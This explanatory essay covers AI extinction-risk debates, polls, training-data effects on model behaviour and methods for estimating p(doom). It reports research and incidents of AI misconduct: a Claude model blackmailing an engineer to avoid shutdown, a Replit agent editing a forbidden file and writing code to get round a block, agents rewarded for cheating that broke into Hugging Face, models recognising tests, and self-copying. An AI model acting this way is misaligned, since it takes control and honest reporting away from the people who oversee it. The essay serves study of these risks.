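Campaigners have reached a similar view of what moves people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is human extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to see themselves in a story about the end of humanity. If they are right, talking about extinction is a rather poor way to get public attention, whether the aim is to warn people or distract them.

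### What the polls show

People were worried about AI well before ChatGPT. In a British poll from 2016, 36% considered it a threat to humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of American adults in May 2023, the figure for a similar question was 61%. Because the polls used different wording and covered different countries, we can't tell from them how much opinion changed.

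Polls that repeat the same question can show how opinion changes. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015, and again in January 2023, whether they worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were worried rose from 44% to 55%. The Pew Research Center has asked for several years whether Americans feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI.

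| Year of Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off, although AI kept improving. Many other people are equally concerned and excited. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* finds the same pattern across American surveys, with concern more common than excitement but many people choosing a middle option when a survey offers one.

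Old films can't easily explain the rise in concern, because people had known about Skynet for nearly 40 years by then. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the extinction statement by scientists and company heads followed in May 2023. Either could have raised concern, as could news reports about jobs and cheating at school. Pew's question also covers every kind of worry, so somebody who fears losing a job and somebody who fears extinction give the same answer. Stories might still influence how people interpret such news, but polls can't measure that.

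### Whether the fear is only a myth

Stories about creations that rebel are much older than AI, so some people conclude that the danger is an old myth retold about machines. Many explanations of the plot's appeal have nothing to do with computers. According to TheJournal.ie, the writer George Zarkadakis thinks it comes from a fear that partners and children may leave us, however good we have been to them. Others point to guilt about slavery. A Washington Post article quoted critics who said that claims about AI extinction "sound closer to a religion than research".

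These explanations may well be correct, but explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and conceived of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. In 1898 Wells had also described a Martian invasion, which never happened. Both ideas came from the same novelist, so only physics and astronomy could show which one to take seriously.

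People should be less confident in a belief if they would have come to hold it whether or not it was true. Suppose somebody puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The idea also feels plausible to them, and they assume this feeling is three times as likely if the danger is real. That raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If they then realise that films would have given them the same feeling even if AI were safe, the feeling is not evidence, and they should return to 10%. They have no reason to drop to zero, because the original 10% did not depend on the feeling.

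How much a person should revise their view therefore depends on what else supports it. Someone whose only reason is that a machine revolt seems natural should give up most of their confidence. The program that turned over a Lego brick and the agents that broke into Hugging Face would be just as good evidence if nobody had ever written *Frankenstein*. Researchers' detailed stories of how a takeover would happen deserve more suspicion, since fiction may have influenced which possibilities they thought of. Turing, for instance, cited Butler's *Erewhon*. Fiction may also have had some influence on the agents at Hugging Face, because language models learn from text that includes science fiction.

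The myth argument is partly reasonable. People have long expected their creations to rebel, and so far none has overthrown them, so the fear alone is not a reliable warning. But nearly all those creations were imaginary or were machines that could not plan, so we can infer little from them about a system that can.

### Whether extinction talk serves AI companies

A more political criticism is that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound enormously powerful, which attracts investors, and by drawing attention away from the harm those products do now. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by some of the same people who put money into AI companies. A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that it encourages an international race, weakens calls for regulation and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

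*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument step by step and finds little evidence for it. Investment in generative AI rose about eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT's success explains this at least as well as the new interest in extinction does, and probably explains that interest too. Executives already had influence over policy. Industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers. Politicians also kept addressing present harms. California's governor, for example, signed several laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

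These replies weaken the charge but don't refute it. Nobody knows how many more laws on present harms California would have passed without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, and one of them, Uuk, works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that headlines don't distract individual readers, but a government department has a fixed budget and a limited number of experts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

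*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the Nature editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Its main principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reply to someone who dismisses extinction as speculative. But a regulator with ten inspectors couldn't work out from it how many to assign to each problem. By itself, the principle would also justify spending on any disaster anyone could imagine, so the probability still matters.

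People on both sides of the debate have interests, so pointing out one side's doesn't settle the matter. Nick Clegg, who was sceptical of futuristic predictions and argued that current problems deserve full attention, was then a senior executive at Meta, which was developing AI. Hinton, by contrast, left Google so he could criticise the industry freely. A company may also want to sound worried in public while controlling what its staff reveal. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to American regulators that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks.

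Readers can sensibly give less weight to an executive's unsupported claim that AI will or won't cause disaster. The argument that AI could overcome humanity doesn't depend on such claims. Wiener and Good published versions of it in the 1960s, before there was an AI industry to promote.

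## Whether stories about hostile AI change how AI behaves

Language models learn from much of the text on the internet, including film plots, science fiction and thousands of essays about AI takeover. Alexander Turner, who helped prove the theorems on power-seeking, suspects that descriptions of misaligned AI in this text make the models less aligned. He discusses this effect, called self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), which he posted under the name TurnTrout.

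### From text to behaviour

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. To predict well, the model has to learn how different characters usually act. In stories, for example, a detective questions suspects, and a spaceship's computer may refuse to open the doors. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls these learned patterns of behaviour "personas".

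The developers then train the model to play one character, a helpful and honest AI assistant. This stage, called post-training, can't cover every situation. It teaches the assistant how to respond when a user asks for a recipe, but it may include nothing like finding an email that says the assistant's operator will delete it tonight. In that case, the model may fall back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do next.

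As a rough illustration, suppose post-training fails to cover 20% of situations, and in half of those the model predicts that an AI would behave badly and acts accordingly. The model then misbehaves in 10% of all situations. Developers can lower the first share by broadening post-training, or the second by changing what the model has learned about AI.

A model can pick up behaviour from a plain description, not just from a story. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

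Something similar seems to have happened by accident at Anthropic, which had published transcripts of an experiment in which an earlier Claude model deceived its trainers. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of that deceptive AI, probably because the transcripts were in its training data. The company had to take extra measures to stop this.

Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, they may have been correct, or researchers may find only what they are looking for. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the text about AI in the training data and keep the rest of the training the same.

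### Changing what a model learns about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI and unfavourable descriptions of intelligent machines such as HAL, which together made up about 9% of the collection. Two more models learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents written by AI. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly when the stakes were high for one model, and behaving well for the other.

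The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would spread to them.

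The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

| Text about AI | Situations that the extra documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good AI | 9% | 6% |
| Most AI text removed, plus good AI | 4% | 4% |

A model guessing at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% might mean only that the model had become less sure what an AI would do. The bad documents also had no effect on the other situations. Removing text about AI gives better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm, but the clearest result by far is that good examples help.

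Tice and colleagues then gave the models identical post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from good examples. The model with extra bad examples ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, which the simplest version of the theory would not predict. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to suppress. But when they added the bad documents only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

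The good examples also worked when the researchers added them only in the final 1% of pretraining. Harmful choices fell to about 15% after post-training, compared with 13% when the examples were added throughout. A company could therefore try this on a model it already has. However, the average score on seven standard ability tests fell slightly but noticeably, from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

These results may not apply to leading models. The post-training was simple, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests, so it was unlikely to correct deception or power-seeking. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do over several hours of work.

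The experiment also provides little evidence about fiction, because the extra documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction. When Tice and colleagues tried stories alone, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse. Much of the text in a story is scenery and plot, and a small model may not be able to apply a friendly companion's example to a decision about its own shutdown.

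### Teaching Claude to behave better

Anthropic had more success with stories when it tried to correct a fault in its own models. In an invented scenario, Claude 4 learned that a company planned to shut it down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it often blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether training on other tasks had caused it, or whether the safety training hadn't covered such situations, so that Claude relied on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the last explanation was largely right. Most of the safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in the scenario Claude was acting by itself and using software tools.

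In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think this happened because the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story, and the name Claude partly brought back the character it had learned to play.

They then compared ways of improving Sonnet 4. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

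| Extra training | Approximate amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the advice conversations, a person had the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, which asks it to be honest and helpful and not to undermine human oversight. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. Askell, Carlsmith and others wrote the constitution, and Carlsmith also set out the six-step argument for AI risk.

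Another weakness of training on cases like the test was that it improved the test scores but not the results of broader audits, so it could hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may also have learned to recognise tests. Transformer reports that in some evaluations it mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for Sonnet 4.

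Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behaved well. None of the stories involved blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, with narration explaining the AI's reasons for acting. The best combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefit of the documents lasted through further training with rewards.

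According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic said the blackmail came mainly from internet text that shows AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The experiments don't establish this, because they added good stories but did not remove bad ones. Good stories could improve a model's behavior even if bad stories had not caused the blackmail.

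Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This broader assessment is less encouraging than the earlier paper but compatible with it. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the obvious method generalized poorly, and their better methods passed a limited set of tests. Lindsey's remark suggests that g in the illustration above is larger than developers hope.

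*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. AI agents designed training to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public tests already measure these faults, and the ones nobody has thought to test for are harder to address.

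### Rewards and pressure from the task

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes AI behavior far more than stories do. The group, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, notes that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its makers trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which is rare among fictional robots. The group expects companies to use a growing share of their computing power to train models to succeed at hard tasks, which would make stories matter less.

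Its example of the danger is an AI agent at the software company Replit. The agent had instructions not to edit a particular file, but it did so anyway because that was the easiest way to do its task. When Replit blocked its access, it wrote a separate program to get round the block, then tried to persuade people to make the change. A strong habit of finishing tasks is enough to cause this behaviour, even if the agent isn't imitating a villain.

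Events in 2026 fit this explanation well. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face incident to training that had rewarded cheating. After several Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. By then Anthropic was already using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to train its new models. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

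The evidence that rewards did not cause the blackmail is weaker than it appears. Kutasov and colleagues observed that the model's behaviour improved during further training with rewards, and took this as a sign that rewards had not caused the problem. But that training was aimed at making the model harmless, so it could not show what months of rewards for programming and other tasks might do.

A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article suggested a simpler reason for the resemblance between fictional and real AI, which is that both may resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. If so, a model that had never come across HAL might still work out a plan to resist shutdown, and a capable model would be more likely to do so than a weak one.

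Stories and rewards could also act together. Training a model to give bad answers on one narrow subject makes it behave badly on many others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes models that, after small changes to their training data, suggested stealing cargo from ships and invited Hitler's cabinet to an imaginary dinner party. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that patterns inside such models represent misaligned personas and help to cause the behaviour. A faulty reward might therefore do more damage if it activates a villainous persona that the model has already learned from its training text.

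Good examples in pretraining might be expected to protect against this. Tice and colleagues tested that idea and found no such protection.

### Whether to keep the arguments out of training data

AI companies could remove stories about hostile AI, and arguments about its dangers, from a model's training data. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing text about AI cut harmful choices by about a third and lowered the average ability score by only one percentage point. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told the publication Transformer that filtering could also make it easier to catch a model trying to defeat security measures. A model that had never read about those measures would have to work out how to get past them, and might make mistakes that people notice.

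Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, though, and combining the good examples with filtering only improved the result from 9% to 4%. The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which is hard to describe without mentioning the harm. A model trained on little text about AI may also learn no clear pattern for how an AI should behave. On personality tests, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the other models' answers.

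Another problem with filtering is that, according to Transformer, it works only if a company catches roughly 90% of the problem text. Labelling stories as good or bad may work better, because the model can apply the distinction to stories that nobody labelled. Even after filtering, a model with internet access can later find what its makers removed, as the Hugging Face agents did when they read about their own test online.

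Some critics go further and ask people not to publish frightening scenarios at all. The AI Futures Project, which has an obvious interest in the question, replies that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". The scale of the main experiment supports this, since its extra documents came to about 5 billion tokens during pretraining alone, as much text as 700,000 essays of 5,000 words. If people stopped publishing these scenarios, others would also lose a chance to understand the danger and argue about it. A company can instead leave an essay out of its training data without stopping anyone from reading it.

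The reply is less convincing for text about a particular model. Anthropic's published transcripts were a tiny part of the internet, but they showed a Claude model deceiving its trainers, and a later Claude model seems to have copied that behavior. Companies therefore have more reason to filter transcripts like these, and detailed accounts of how they monitor their models, out of training data than to remove novels like *Frankenstein*.

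## How people put numbers on the risk, and why they disagree

"P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Public estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. According to Axios, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at 10% to 25%, while LeCun thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton gave a figure of 10% to 20% in August 2026 and said that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) had listed his estimate as about 50%.

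*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for making these estimates and no past catastrophe of this kind to learn from. Some researchers try to improve on gut feeling by splitting the question into smaller ones and multiplying the probabilities they assign to each.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

Carlsmith's total of about 5% in 2021 came from the figures below, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

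| Step, in brief | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| They disempower humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post introducing the work, calls the result "highly-unstable". Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points would change the answer to 12%, and lowering each by ten points would change it to 1.8%.

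The probability for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. At step five, the reader judges whether AI could disempower humanity after companies have released dangerous systems and some of those systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. A reader who pictures today's world instead will probably choose too low a number, and multiplying it by the others counts the same doubts twice.

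The estimate also depends on how many steps are listed. Six steps at 70% each give 12%, but twelve give 1.4%. Splitting a step in two doesn't make a disaster any less likely, so each half of a 70% step should get about 84%. People who are reluctant to go much above 70% can therefore reach a very low estimate by writing a longer list. The same habit can also produce a very high estimate. Someone who believed that humanity would survive only if four things all went right, and gave each an even chance, would put the risk at 94%.

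Carlsmith's figure also leaves out anything that happens after 2070 and disasters that follow a different path, such as terrorists using an obedient AI to design a virus.

### Multiplying the failures of safeguards

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start instead with four routes to survival. They estimate the chance that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply those chances. If each route has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. They work through the opinions of several imaginary people.

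| Outlook | Technical barrier works | Ban works | Goals are harmless | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in harmless goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

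The strong optimist thinks each route is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, but the pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the optimist's. A more hesitant pessimist, who gives each route a 5% to 25% chance of working, puts the risk between 32% and 81%. The paper mistakenly gives the lower figure as 24%.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If a barrier or a ban has at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of arriving. To keep the overall risk below 5%, harmless goals and oversight together would in that case have to work more than 75% of the time. They think the difficulties with each route make that much confidence hard to defend. Svarc thinks the systems' goals could well be harmless. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never claimed to prove otherwise, and argued only that failure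 is likely enough to matter.

Dung points out that the two methods err in opposite directions. Either list may miss some routes, so multiplying along the routes to disaster gives a lower bound on the risk, and multiplying along the routes to survival gives an upper bound. He recommends comparing the two, because a lower bound above the upper bound reveals a mistake. For instance, Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10%, from May 2022, is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%. Both figures could still be right, because Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of political control and Cappelen and colleagues do not.

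In reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing possible reasons for absence, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Some other reason might keep the friend away, but that would be surprising. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no such experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence. Neither figure is a true bound if the guesses behind it are wrong.

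Vredenburgh objects that a technical barrier might not end the danger, because risk could still build up slowly across many fairly weak AI systems. The three reply that their definition of a technical barrier excludes such a case, because the systems turned out to be powerful enough to destroy humanity. This keeps the calculation consistent, but a reader who is 90% sure that AI research will stall can't simply enter 90% in the first column, because that figure may include cases where weak systems still destroy humanity.

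### When one cause defeats several safeguards

Multiplying the four 50% chances of failure together is correct only if each safeguard is equally likely to fail whether or not the others do. Suppose there is an even chance of an all-out race between AI companies, and each safeguard fails 80% of the time in a race and 20% of the time otherwise. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall. But all four fail together 41% of the time in a race (0.8⁴) and 0.16% of the time otherwise (0.2⁴), which averages about 21%, more than three times the 6.25% for independent safeguards.

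Cappelen and colleagues' method can handle this, because it uses the chance that each safeguard fails assuming the earlier ones have failed. But few people could work out those chances by intuition. Here they are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, rising because each failure makes it more likely that a race is under way.

Not knowing how reliable safeguards are has a similar effect. Someone might think that all four safeguards fail at the same rate, and that this rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The average rate is then 50%. If the rate were known to be 50%, the chance that all four fail would be about 6%, but averaged over every possible rate it is 20%, because high failure rates raise the average so much. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, likewise argues that a person with no reason to prefer one answer over another should arrive at a higher risk than the model's initial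 estimate, given how its layers are related.

In that example, the true figure still has an even chance of being below 6.25%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates warns that averages mislead when people multiply guesses that each span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not under 3%. This is a good reason to find out whether we are in one of the dangerous cases, but someone who has to act before finding out must still take those cases into account, as the average does.

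The whole calculation could also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an estimate is suspect when it is much smaller than the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it. Their test case was the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. If the reasoning behind the strong optimist's 0.01% has a 5% chance of being badly mistaken, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is about 0.5%, or fifty times as high. Yampolskiy's 99.99% has the same weakness, because the 0.01% chance of survival it implies is far smaller than the chance that his argument contains an error.

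### Surveys and forecasts

In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked, without setting a deadline, how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 of the researchers answered this question. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

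Other participants got a narrower question, about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. A narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, so these numbers depend in good part on the wording, or on who happened to get which question.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading one another, but the gap hardly changed.

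Neither group is clearly more believable. Superforecasters earned their records on questions whose answers are known within a few years, such as elections, where past cases are a useful guide. Specialists know the subject better, but people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, sooner than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. That is a reason to trust their forecasts of AI's abilities less, but it doesn't tell us much about whether capable AI would turn on people.

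| Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 272 experts | Published 2026 | Catastrophic harm from AI, 2025–2030 | 12.8% to 21.5%, by type of risk |
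| 241 language models | November 2026 | Same as the AI researchers | Median 10% |

The 272 experts took part in a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios reported in September 2026. They assumed that companies would carry on as they are. Their lowest figure was for false information and their highest was for dangerous AI capabilities. The harm they were estimating can be catastrophic and still leave nearly everybody alive, even though the numbers look alarming beside the others.

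Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 AI models. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than people gave. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. These answers shouldn't be counted as 241 further opinions, because the models' training data includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written.

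One estimate drew a great deal of attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, replied that AI could kill all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. News reports sometimes conflated Coxon's warning with Hubinger's estimate.

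This is a much stronger claim than Carlsmith's, because it concerns extinction alone and allows only ten years. Hubinger knows more than most people about safety research at a leading company. But he gave no calculation, and his knowledge bears mainly on whether AI will have the wrong goals. It helps less in judging whether such an AI could kill everyone while it still needed human workers.

### Which premises divide people

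In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where opposing arguments diverge. They used three language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 pairs.

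The models then searched each pair for "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The table compares these with the kinds of premise the speakers used.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
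| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The rest of the disagreement came from definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do at present. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure. LeCun argues that every past technology has produced countermeasures, and Yampolskiy replies that humanity couldn't try again after extinction.

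Across the whole set, the pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. The optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, but AI's progress in 2026 has weakened that argument considerably. They also argued that designed machines lack the drives that evolution gave us. Recent progress has weakened this argument less, because it depends on what training does, not on how capable the systems are.

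Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and language models did nearly all the sorting. Two human reviewers raised no objection to 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they were checking whether the arguments reflected what the speakers meant, not whether the models had identified the disagreements correctly. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, which helps only if those premises match what the speakers believe.

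Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn them. The experts also fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

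### Whether argument narrows the gap

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, debate and revise their forecasts over about two months. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap remained wide after this long discussion, which suggests that ignorance of the other side's case is not the main cause of the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues note that the project also traced the dispute to differences in forecasts and ideas about causes, rather than to moral conflict.

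The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. On a broader definition of a bad outcome, the worried group put the chance over the next thousand years at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Many of the sceptics were therefore not confident that AI would stay harmless, but they expected change to come slowly, which would leave people time to respond.

The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would change participants' minds. One of the best candidates was independent testers finding that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown, though participants expected even this to close only a small part of the gap. Palisade's test has since shown an AI system copying itself under easy conditions. Nobody has shown all three abilities together against defenders trying to stop the system.

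### What the numbers can support

Waiting to see what happens will do little to show who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. If there is no catastrophe, the outcome favours the second forecaster only slightly, because the first gave it a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. If there is a catastrophe, nobody may be left to compare the forecasts. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, or of how often it will break its instructions, are far easier to check.

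Rough figures can still help people decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares the situation to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers who feared a disaster also had no large statistical trials to cite. Waiting for better numbers carries risks too.

With 8 billion people alive, a safety measure that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save 24 million lives on average if the specialists' 3% is right, and about 3 million if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. If the measure is cheap, it is worth taking on either figure, so the two groups don't need to settle their dispute first. But a worldwide ban on advanced AI would give up large benefits, perhaps including medicines that save millions of lives. Whether a ban is worthwhile could depend on which figure is right, and the estimates are not good enough to settle that. The size of the reduction, here a tenth, is also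 a guess, and often a shakier one than the estimate of the risk itself.

The answer also depends on how many AI systems a decision covers. Vredenburgh observes that a rule against taking serious risks may permit each AI system individually but forbid all of them together. If each of 1,000 releases carried an independent 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9.5%. A regulator who assessed the releases one at a time and accepted any risk that small would approve them all.
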